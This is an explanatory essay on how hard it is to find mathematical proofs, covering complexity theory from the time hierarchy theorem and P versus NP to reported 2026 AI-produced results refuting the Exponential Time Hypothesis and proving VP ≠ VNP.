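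Second-order logic allows this, and the proof there is short. We call a set inductive if it contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. We call a number x tame if the set of all y for which f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set is itself inductive. We can prove from the axioms that 1 is tame, and that x + 1 is tame whenever x is. Applying the second fact four times shows that 5 is tame, so f(5, 5) belongs to every inductive set. The numbers with property d form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has the property. The same proof works in ZFC because ZFC is a theory of sets.

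The provers that Benzmüller and colleagues tested in 2022 could not solve the problem unaided. Once the researchers supplied definitions of "inductive" and of "f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set", several provers found the lemmas and the whole short proof by themselves. One prover took a few milliseconds with a version that combined the two definitions. Nearly all the difficulty was in thinking of the definitions, which somewhat supports Klainerman's view that discovering concepts is the creative part of mathematics.

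### Problems that provably take a long time

Long proofs are one obstacle. Another is that some questions take a long time to answer even though an algorithm can answer every one of them. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the basic result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. Roughly, it states that for any reasonable time limit, there are problems that no program can solve within the limit but that some program can solve with a little more time. The proof adds a clock to Turing's halting argument:

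1. Choose a limit, such as n³ steps for a program whose text has n symbols.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program p and runs p on its own text for at most n³ steps. If p answers "yes" in that time, D answers "no". Otherwise D answers "yes".
3. D always finishes. It takes somewhat more than n³ steps, because it has to keep count and look up p's instructions.
4. Suppose some program q always gives the same answers as D but never needs more than n³ steps. Run both on q's text. Since q finishes in time, D gives the opposite answer to q, so the two don't always agree after all.

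The same argument works for numbers other than 3. There are problems that a program can solve in n⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps but that no program can solve in n⁴⁹⁹⁹. There are also problems that a program can solve in exponential time but that no program can solve in polynomial time. The theorem covers every possible program, including those that only a superintelligence could think of.

D answers a contrived question, but natural questions can be as hard or harder. An example is deciding which sentences are true in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition that an algorithm can decide. One of its sentences is "for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1", which means that every number is even or odd. *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (Fischer and Rabin, 1974) proves that there is a constant c greater than 0 such that any algorithm that decides all such sentences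 takes more than 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps on some sentence of n symbols, for every sufficiently large n.

This is doubly exponential growth. If c were one tenth, and the bound already applied to sentences of 100 symbols, one such sentence would take more than 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. For 200 symbols, the number of steps would have more than 315,000 digits. These figures are illustrative, since the theorem guarantees the growth for large n but doesn't give the number of steps for any particular sentence length.

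This theory is too weak to define multiplication in general, but Fischer and Rabin found that fairly short sentences about addition can describe multiplication correctly for all numbers up to a gigantic limit. That is enough to describe very long runs of a program, so the theory's difficulty follows from a version of the clock argument.

Their bound also applies to procedures that may guess at every step and that succeed if any series of guesses works, so even a mathematician with perfect intuition about what to try next could not avoid it. For any complete set of easily recognised axioms, the same bound applies to the length of the shortest proofs, so some true sentences have no short proof. Everyday sentences are usually much easier. Lean's omega routine, for example, settles many simple facts about addition and order in a fraction of a second.

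Chess is another example. The ordinary 8-by-8 game is finite, so one enormous table could in principle list the best move in every position, and a theorem about growth doesn't apply. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an n-by-n board, with more pieces on larger boards and no rule that ends long games in a draw. They showed how to translate any problem solvable in exponential time into a position where White can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes". A polynomial-time method for judging positions would therefore solve all those problems in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. The proof would not work if a draw rule ended games after a number of moves that grew only polynomially with the board.

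A problem can have a huge number of possibilities and still be easy. In a later article, Fraenkel used nim to reject the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. Moderately large games of nim have more moves than chess, yet nim has a very easy winning strategy. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can judge a position without searching through the possible games, by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player about to move loses against correct play. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6, for example, become 011, 101 and 110, with two 1s in every column. A large number of possible proofs likewise doesn't make a problem hard. To show that a problem is hard, one has to prove that no shortcut exists.

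Mathematicians have proved this for n-by-n chess and Presburger arithmetic without relying on any conjecture, so the results would hold even if P equaled NP.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a polynomial number of steps. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, meaning a piece of evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, 89 is a certificate for "Does 8,633 have a factor between 1 and 100?" Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, meaning that whenever we can check answers quickly, we can also find them quickly.

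The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. We have a list of conditions, each on at most three variables that can be true or false, and we have to decide whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives an example that amounts to this:

- a or b or c
- not a, or b, or not c
- a, or not b, or d
- not a, or not c, or not d

Setting a and b to true and c and d to false satisfies all four conditions, and anyone can check this in a few seconds. With four variables there are only 16 combinations to try, but with 100 variables there are too many for anyone to try them all.

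In 1971 Cook proved that 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm that translates it into 3-SAT. Leonid Levin independently found a similar result. The translation starts with the program that checks the problem's certificates. It describes a run of this program with true-or-false variables, such as "the head is on square 12 at step 40", and adds conditions that require each step to follow from the one before. The unknown certificate appears as variables without fixed values. Some choice of values satisfies all the conditions exactly when some certificate passes the check.

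If 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, so does every problem in NP. The same would follow from a polynomial-time algorithm for any of the many hundreds of other known NP-complete problems, including Sudoku on boards of any size and the yes-or-no version of the travelling salesman problem.

Searching for proofs of limited length is an NP-complete problem. The task is to decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a consistent formal system such as ZFC. If it does, a program can check that proof line by line, so the problem is in NP. To show that it is NP-complete, we can turn any instance of 3-SAT into the statement "some choice of values satisfies these conditions". If the statement is true, it has a fairly short proof, which gives the values and checks each condition. If it is false, a consistent system has no proof of it. So if we choose n just large enough for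 the short proof, a program that decides whether such proofs exist can also solve 3-SAT.

One technical condition is that we must write n in unary, as a row of n strokes, so that the input is at least as long as the proof. In ordinary digits, 1,000,000 adds only seven digits to the input, and even reading a proof of a million symbols would take too many steps to count as polynomial. Writing n in ordinary digits also lets us translate problems that need exponential time into questions about proofs, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists even if P equals NP.

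### Gödel's letter

Gödel asked how long it takes to find a proof fifteen years before Cook's theorem. His letter of 20 March 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (Gödel, 1956), describes a machine that takes a formula of first-order logic and a number n, and determines whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. Gödel wrote φ(n) for the number of steps the machine needs on the hardest formula, and asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

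Gödel thought the consequences would be of the greatest significance if the number of steps needed to determine whether a statement has a proof of length n grew only like k·n or k·n², for some constant k. He thought machines could then take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, because one could choose n so large that if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. If k were 1 and the search took k·n² steps, a computer carrying out a billion steps a second could search for proofs of a million symbols in about 17 minutes. An exhaustive search would have to check more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings.

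Gödel considered growth this slow "entirely possible", for two reasons. First, the only lower bound that seemed to follow from the undecidability proofs was k·n, which doesn't rule out a fast machine. Samuel Buss presented a proof of that bound in 1992, according to the notes to another translation of Gödel's letter. Second, such a machine would only reduce the N steps of trial and error to about log N or (log N)², and he knew of other problems where this had happened. His example was testing whether a number leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when both are divided by a given prime, which can be done with a method similar to Euclid's algorithm. He also wondered how quickly one could test whether a number is prime. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena answered this in 2002 with a polynomial-time test.

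The letter came to light only in the late 1980s. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that Gödel's question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. Gödel was more hopeful than later researchers. Cook reports that most of them believe P and NP differ.

### Statements that may have no short proof

Values that satisfy a set of 3-SAT conditions are a short proof that the conditions can be satisfied. It is much less clear what a short proof that no such values exist would look like.

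One 3-SAT problem of this kind is about Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of two numbers add up to the square of a third. The problem is whether we can colour each number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue so that no triple has only one colour. Each triple gives two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue. If we stop at 7,824, such a colouring exists, and writing it down proves this. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that none exists for 7,825. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes, although 800 processors found it in only two days. Someone may yet find a much shorter one.

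Logicians usually put the question in terms of tautologies, which are formulas that are true whatever values their variables have. The formula "these conditions fail" is a tautology exactly when nothing satisfies the conditions. A table of every possible case will prove any tautology, but each new variable doubles the table's size. Cook and his student Robert Reckhow asked whether a better proof system could give short proofs of all tautologies. Their definition of a proof system requires only that it prove every tautology and nothing else, and that a polynomial-time program can check its proofs. ZFC qualifies when used to prove that formulas are tautologies, as long as everything it proves about them is true.

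Cook and Reckhow showed that a proof system with polynomial-length proofs of every tautology exists if and only if NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates that are easy to check. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ. If they do, in every proof system some tautologies have no short proof, so better searching would not help with those. If P equals NP, every tautology has a short proof, because a polynomial-time algorithm could decide that the formula is a tautology, and the record of its run would be the proof.

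So far, researchers have proved such limits only for particular proof systems. In 1985 Armin Haken proved one for resolution, the basic method behind many programs that solve 3-SAT. He showed that resolution proofs grow exponentially with n for formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The ordinary argument takes one line because it uses counting. Other proof systems can express counting and prove the same formulas in polynomial length. As with Boolos's example, a reasoner that cannot find a short proof may just need a more expressive language.

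### What a fast algorithm for NP would give mathematicians

Cook writes that if someone found a practical algorithm for 3-SAT, a computer could use it to find "a formal proof of any theorem that has a proof of reasonable length". He adds that such theorems may well include all of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these, so the proof that Alpöge announced, if it is correct, would be an example of what Cook had in mind.

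We could write out the proof using an algorithm that only answers yes or no. We would first ask whether a proof with at most n symbols exists. If it does, we would ask whether one begins with the first symbol of the alphabet, then the second, and so on until the answer is "yes". Repeating this for each position builds the whole proof in a polynomial number of questions. The proof might be unreadable, but Cook suggests that if we could also write a program that recognises intelligible proofs, the same algorithm could search for those.

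An algorithm can take polynomial time and still be impractical. Cook gives the example of a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps, which would never finish even for n = 10. Proving that P equals NP might therefore change nothing for mathematicians.

Even with a practical algorithm, the time needed would grow with the length of the proof. If the shortest proof has a googolplex symbols, writing it down takes a googolplex steps. The hardest sentences of Presburger arithmetic would still take doubly exponential time, and Antihydra might still run forever without anyone being able to prove that it does.

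Gödel thought that if his machine found nothing for a large enough n, people could stop thinking about the problem. His own speed-up theorem is a reason for caution. A machine might show that a conjecture has no ZFC proof with fewer than a trillion symbols, which would rule out any ZFC proof a person could read. But the conjecture might still have a ten-page proof from ZFC plus one more axiom.

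## How sure is it that finding proofs is hard?

A practical algorithm for 3-SAT would find any proof of reasonable length. Most experts think no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced an algorithm for 3-SAT that many researchers had thought impossible and, a few weeks later, purported proofs that some related calculations have no fast method. These results gave experts reason to re-examine their arguments that 3-SAT has no practical algorithm.

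### Why most experts think P and NP differ

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times on whether P equals NP. The share who thought that the two differ rose from 61 per cent in 2002 to 83 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019. Among those he counted as experts in 2019, the share was 99 per cent.

*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Gasarch and Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, gives the two usual arguments that P ≠ NP, in notes that were already two years old. The first is that many people have looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and all have failed. The second is that such an algorithm could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which seems too good to be true. The notes' author finds the second argument more convincing, though still not a proof.

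The two arguments support each other. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this way. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. People who schedule airline crews or lay out circuit boards have worked on their own problems using different methods, and any of them could have stumbled on a fast algorithm for all of NP.

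Aaronson has long stressed another kind of evidence, which comes from problems that are almost easy. If every condition in a 3-SAT problem mentions exactly three different variables, setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average, or 87.5 per cent. This is because a condition fails only if all three of its variables come out the wrong way. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing 88 per cent is as hard as solving 3-SAT exactly, even when some setting would satisfy every condition. If P equals NP, a fast algorithm could satisfy every condition whenever that is possible, and it would be an odd coincidence that the known easy methods stop exactly where the hardness proofs begin. Researchers have found many thresholds like this one.

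### Why nobody has proved it

A proof that P differs from NP has to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Attempts often fail at this point. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) object that a published, claimed proof that P and NP differ makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

Researchers have also proved that several familiar types of argument cannot work. These results are known as barriers.

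The oldest known barrier to settling whether P equals NP is relativisation. The clock argument behind the time hierarchy theorem would still work if every program could consult some extra device, such as one that answers halting questions. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one device that makes P equal to NP for programs that can consult it, and another that makes them differ. An argument that works with every such device therefore cannot settle the question.

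Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the natural-proofs barrier in 1994. It concerns circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. To show that small circuits cannot compute some function, researchers usually look for an easily tested property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit has. But much of modern cryptography depends on functions that have small circuits and yet look random. Testing for the property would tell these functions apart from truly random ones and break the cryptography. So if the cryptography is secure, this kind of proof cannot show that problems in NP need large circuits. Showing that they do was the most promising route to proving that P and NP differ.

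Around 1990, researchers got past relativisation by translating logical formulas into polynomials and evaluating them at numbers other than 0 and 1. This led to several famous theorems, but not to a solution of P versus NP. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson explained why with a barrier they called algebrisation. They gave programs access to devices that can also evaluate polynomials, and showed that P and NP can still be either equal or different, depending on the device.

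The three barriers apply to particular proof methods, and they aren't evidence for or against P equaling NP. A successful proof would need at least one step that avoids all three.

### Hard at worst, or hard usually?

Even if P and NP differ, problems in NP might only rarely be hard. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all compatible with what anyone had proved. He imagined a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer the class can check.

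- In Algorithmica, P equals NP and the algorithm is practical. Gauss can solve anything the teacher sets.
- In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are so rare that the teacher needs about as long to find one as Gauss needs to solve it.
- In Pessiland, the teacher can easily produce hard problems, but not together with their answers. He can't solve them either, so he has nothing to show the class.
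- In Minicrypt, he can produce hard problems along with their answers. This is enough for digital signatures and for encryption between people who already share a key.
- In Cryptomania, two people who have never met can also agree on a secret while everyone listens. Public-key encryption, which protects most internet traffic, needs this.

For mathematics, the difference between Heuristica and the last three worlds matters at least as much as whether P equals NP. In Heuristica, P and NP differ, but a machine could quickly find a proof for nearly every statement anyone was likely to ask about, if a reasonably short proof existed. Fortnow similarly writes that P and NP could differ while practical programs "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

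The main evidence that we live in Cryptomania is that public-key encryption has survived decades of attack. That evidence became less clear in late 2026. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that several reliable sources had made him virtually certain that AI companies were holding back discoveries about breaking codes, but he was much less confident about what the discoveries were. In early December, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that US security agencies had issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography, and that Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI and others had joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum encryption. Post-quantum systems rely on different problems, which experts expect to be hard even for quantum computers.

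Someone may have found a fast way to break a widely used cryptographic system, but that alone would not put us in Algorithmica, because the problems behind the older systems, such as factoring large numbers, are probably not NP-complete. The advice to switch systems makes sense only if some other problems are still hard in typical cases.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP differ, then 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, but it might not take much more. For example, an algorithm that needed 2 to the power √n steps for a problem with n variables would not be polynomial, yet it would solve a problem with 100 variables in about a thousand steps. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no such algorithm exists. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, says that, for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst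 case. In effect, each extra variable multiplies the work by at least a fixed factor greater than 1.

A stronger version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, where each condition can involve up to k variables. Under SETH, as k grows, the number of steps the best possible algorithm needs approaches 2ⁿ, the number needed to try every assignment.

Researchers had less reason to believe ETH than to believe that P and NP differ. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match is NP-complete, but a known algorithm does it for n countries in roughly 2 to the power of a constant times √n steps. So a problem can be NP-complete without needing exponential time. In 2019 Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, published his estimates that P and NP were 80 per cent likely to be different, ETH was 70 per cent likely to be true and SETH only 25 per cent. Fortnow had expressed a common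 attitude in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions like SETH but computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that ETH is false. Anthropic released its own proof a few hours later. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, the two companies' models had reached nearly identical arguments on the same day, 16 October.

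Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's exact result. For any fixed k, the algorithm decides whether a k-SAT problem with n variables and m conditions has a solution. It is deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices, and it even counts the solutions. Apart from a factor that is polynomial in n + m, the number of steps is at most

2 to the power C · n · (log log n) / √(log n),

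where C is a constant that the paper's notation leaves unstated. Under ETH the exponent would have to be at least a fixed multiple of n. Here the multiple is C · (log log n) / √(log n), which eventually shrinks towards zero as n grows. That refutes ETH and SETH together, since SETH implies ETH.

### Is the new algorithm any faster?

The multiple shrinks extremely slowly. Suppose C is 1 and the logarithms are base 2. For 65,536 variables, log n is 16 and log log n is 4, so the multiple is 4/√16 = 1. The bound is then 2ⁿ, the same as for trying every combination. For somewhat smaller problems, the bound is worse than that.

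The fastest earlier algorithm for 3-SAT does make random choices and takes about 1.307ⁿ steps. Both rows below for the new algorithm leave out the polynomial factor.

| Steps in the worst case | 100 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every combination, 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Earlier record, 1.307ⁿ | about 4 × 10¹¹ | about 2 × 10¹¹⁶ |
| New bound if C = 1 | about 8 × 10³¹ | about 2 × 10³¹⁶ |
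| New bound if C = ½ | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵⁸ |

At a billion steps a second, the earlier algorithm would need about seven minutes for 100 variables and roughly 10¹⁰⁰ years for 1,000. If C is 1, the new bound falls below the earlier record only at about 10¹⁶⁸ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If C is ½, it does so at about 10¹⁷ variables, and if C is below about 0.36, the new bound is lower at every size. The size at which the new bound becomes lower therefore depends almost entirely on C, which the theorem does not give, and on the polynomial factor.

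Fortnow doubts that the method will ever be useful. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of it will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind most practical programs for 3-SAT. These programs make a guess, follow its consequences until two conditions clash, and then add a condition that prevents the same clash from recurring. They can solve many industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, but they still take exponential time in the worst case.

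The theorem does have a consequence for proof search, which Bernardo Subercaseaux observed and Fortnow mentions in his post on the refutation. It concerns programs that are allowed lucky guesses, such as one that guesses a proof and then checks it. If a program like this takes T steps on a standard kind of Turing machine, an ordinary program can do the same job in at most 2 to the power C · T · (log log T)³ / √(log T) steps, for some constant C. So in theory there is a slightly faster way to find out whether a proof exists than trying every guess. But the saving is so small that it would disappear if the number of steps needed to check each symbol grew even slowly with the length of the proof.

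### How well has anyone checked the refutation?

OpenAI's proof comes with a version in Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but one that still refutes ETH. So a computer has checked that ETH is false, but not the exact bound given above.

OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams to organise an independent review. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three warned people not to treat their involvement as certification. They asked for all the raw data, and OpenAI agreed to publish it and to pay for a conference. The day before, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended that AI companies not choose reviewers in advance, because this gives some researchers access before others. The three do not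 appear to have published a verdict by early December.

Other people have worked through the argument in the meantime. Within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof with a weaker bound, and Fortnow concluded that it was "safe to assume" ETH was false, although he had not verified the proof. A month later the applied mathematician John D. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a still simpler refutation had appeared. Working out these simpler proofs gave people a good chance to find any serious mistake in the original. So even without the official review, the case against ETH is stronger than it would be with only a company's announcement and a Lean file.

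### What happens to results that relied on ETH

Researchers have used ETH to show that many other problems are hard. One is finding k people who are all friends with each other in a network of n people. Checking every group of k takes about nᵏ steps. If ETH is true, the power of n has to grow in proportion to k in every algorithm, so none can do much better.

That theorem is still correct, because it only covers the case where ETH is true. But we can no longer use it to judge how long the problem takes. There may be a much faster algorithm, or the old limit may hold for some other reason. Geekweek reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers assumed ETH. In NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara says about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look.

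A clever enough algorithm can overturn a limit that is only conjectured. The limits for n-by-n chess and Presburger arithmetic have been proved without relying on a conjecture, so no algorithm can overturn them unless the proofs contain a mistake or the axioms are inconsistent. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence could never do something should therefore say whether the limit is proved or conjectured. Before October 2026, "3-SAT needs exponential time" was a common example of a limit no machine could get around.

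### Determinants and permanents

Four weeks after the refutation, the two companies claimed proofs of a lower bound, which is a much rarer kind of result. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers, called a matrix, into a single number. For a matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row:

- the determinant is ad − bc
- the permanent is ad + bc

If a 2-by-2 matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), its determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and its permanent is 4 + 6 = 10. For larger matrices, each product uses one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that a 13-by-13 matrix has more than six billion such products.

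The determinant has a shortcut. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so we can create zeros until almost all the products are zero. In the example, subtracting three times the top row from the bottom row gives the rows 1, 2 and 0, −2. The determinant is 1 × (−2) − 2 × 0 = −2, as before. But the permanent has changed from 10 to −2, so the shortcut does not work for permanents.

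Suppose the rows of a matrix stand for people and the columns for jobs, with a 1 wherever a person can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent is the number of ways to give each person a different job they can do. In 1979 Leslie Valiant proved that computing permanents of matrices of 0s and 1s is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

Valiant also conjectured that no small algebraic circuit can compute the permanent. An algebraic circuit starts with variables and constants and builds a polynomial by adding and multiplying, and it can reuse intermediate results. Roughly, VP is the class of polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP contains the polynomials we get by taking one from VP and adding up its values over all the ways to set some of its variables to 0 or 1, a sum that may have exponentially many terms. The determinant is in VP and the permanent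 is in VNP. Valiant showed that the two classes are the same exactly when the permanent is in VP, at least in number systems where 1 + 1 is not 0. (If 1 + 1 is 0, then plus and minus are the same, so the permanent is just the determinant.) Valiant's conjecture is that VP and VNP differ. It is the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, and researchers had long seen it as an easier problem to try first.

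On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI followed about six hours later. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's paper gives a lower bound of 2 to the power c · (log n)^(4/3) for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix, for some positive constant c. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3.

Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but only when n is very large. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, Anthropic's bound passes n³ when n reaches 2²⁷, about 134 million, and n¹⁰ when n reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The best known method for permanents takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the number of steps actually needed could still be anywhere in a wide range. The new lower bound is therefore compatible with October's algorithm for counting the solutions of k-SAT problems, which takes slightly less than exponential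 time. The bound implies only that a related task takes at least slightly more than polynomial time.

kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* puts the length of Anthropic's paper at about 70 pages and its Lean proof at about 73,000 lines. Three independently written checking programs have accepted the Lean proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). OpenAI published a Lean version too. But Anthropic's own notes on its proof, which NDTV quotes, state that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." So VP versus VNP has two machine-checked proofs, and as yet nobody has publicly documented a full review of either by mathematicians.

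### Why this does not settle P versus NP

An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also look at the individual digits of a number, compare two numbers, and take different steps depending on the result. So a proof that the permanent has no small algebraic circuit wouldn't rule out a program that computes it quickly.

Fortnow gives an example of how much the two settings can differ. Given an algebraic circuit for a polynomial of reasonable degree, we can quickly test whether the polynomial is always zero by plugging in random numbers, since a polynomial that is not always zero rarely gives zero at a random point. The matching question for logical circuits is whether a formula is always false. Random guesses don't help there, because a formula may be true for just one of 2ⁿ possible inputs. The question is NP-complete even for very simple circuits.

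The method of the new proofs may matter more than the theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that both proofs seem to compress the problem in a complicated way and then finish with diagonalisation, the kind of argument Turing used for the halting problem. He expects this to avoid the natural-proofs barrier, because diagonalisation relies on one specially built function rather than on a property that most functions share. He could not yet explain how the proofs avoid the algebraic version of relativisation. It is unknown whether anything similar could work for ordinary programs, and Fortnow writes that the result does not supply a technique for them.

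### Multiplying matrices

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks within larger matrices reduces the total to about n^2.81. Researchers have since tried to find the smallest possible exponent, which they call ω. It cannot be less than 2, since there are n² entries to write down, and many experts expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024 researchers had shown that it was at most about 2.3714.

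OpenAI lowered this to 9/4, or 2.25, in papers released on 6 October 2026. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that a Lean proof accompanied this result. On 24 November the company published a proof that the exponent cannot be lower, so ω is exactly 9/4. Root.cz reports that a Lean proof also covers the main claims of the November paper. By early December, mathematicians had had less than two weeks to study that paper.

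For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. These figures leave out constant factors, which may be enormous, so the new method is not necessarily a thousand times faster.

Aaronson found the lower bound more surprising than the algorithm. He had not expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. He had doubted that ω was 2, but only because he saw no strong argument for it. The expert consensus on ETH was too pessimistic about algorithms, but the common guess that ω was 2 was too optimistic, which is one reason not to take the refutation of ETH as a sign that every supposedly hard problem will turn out to be easy.

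### What the experts think now

Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ has hardly moved. He put it at 97 per cent before the refutation of ETH, lowered it to 95 per cent afterwards, and raised it to 96 per cent when the proofs about VP and VNP appeared. Such small changes seem right, because an algorithm that takes slightly less than exponential time is still very far from a polynomial one, and a lower bound for algebraic circuits is still very far from one for all programs. The refutation does weaken the argument from decades of failure, though, because people had also spent decades failing to find an algorithm like October's even though one existed.

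Williams had publicly doubted ETH for years. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he says he felt "vindicated", while Impagliazzo says he would have preferred a person to make the discovery and explain how they had thought of it. A weaker source, twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough*, suggests that Williams now takes P = NP more seriously. It includes an explanation written by Claude, according to which Williams said that computer scientists should give the possibility more weight. In 2019 he had already put the probability at about 20 per cent, much higher than most of his colleagues did.

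Fortnow was sure before these results that P and NP differ, and he still is. He disagrees with Aaronson about whether a proof is near. The day after OpenAI and Anthropic published their proofs about VP and VNP, Fortnow wrote that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". The next day, after the result on ω, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ was "not far". On 3 December Fortnow repeated that he did not expect to see one in his lifetime. He argues that we don't understand computation well enough even to know why neural networks work as well as they do, and a proof would have to show that no neural network of feasible size, and no other efficient algorithm, can solve NP-complete problems.

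A reader named Patrick replied that AI might soon do centuries of mathematical research in months or days, so Fortnow would need to be confident that people could not solve the problem even in centuries. He compared the problem to Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Proving the conjecture also meant ruling out every possible arrangement, and it must once have looked hopeless, but people eventually did it with methods Kepler could not have imagined.

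Patrick's reply seems fair. Nobody has a good approach today, which would be a reason to expect a long wait if research continued at its old speed, but it has sped up lately. Fortnow admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and that he didn't imagine it would be finding proofs within five years. Aaronson, though, offers only a feeling after an extraordinary week, and doesn't outline how the proof would go. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford takes a position between them in РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. He thinks the work on VP and VNP could bring researchers closer to settling P versus NP, but that they will probably need new approaches.

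A proof that P and NP differ would rule out Algorithmica but leave Impagliazzo's other four worlds open. Mathematicians would then know that no fast method finds every short proof, but not whether the theorems they care about are among the hard cases.

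## How much computation could any physical machine perform?

Complexity theorists count the steps a problem needs. How many steps a machine can take depends on physics, because every machine is made of matter, uses energy and takes up space. Physicists have found limits that apply to any machine, whatever its design.

We can compare these limits by how long a string a machine could find if it tried every possibility, as in an exhaustive search for a proof. If each operation tests one string and each character takes 8 bits, every extra character multiplies the work by 256.

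### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives this limit as about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule.

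The basic laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state. Erasing a memory cell sets it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before, so the difference between the two cases must remain somewhere outside the cell. It ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat.

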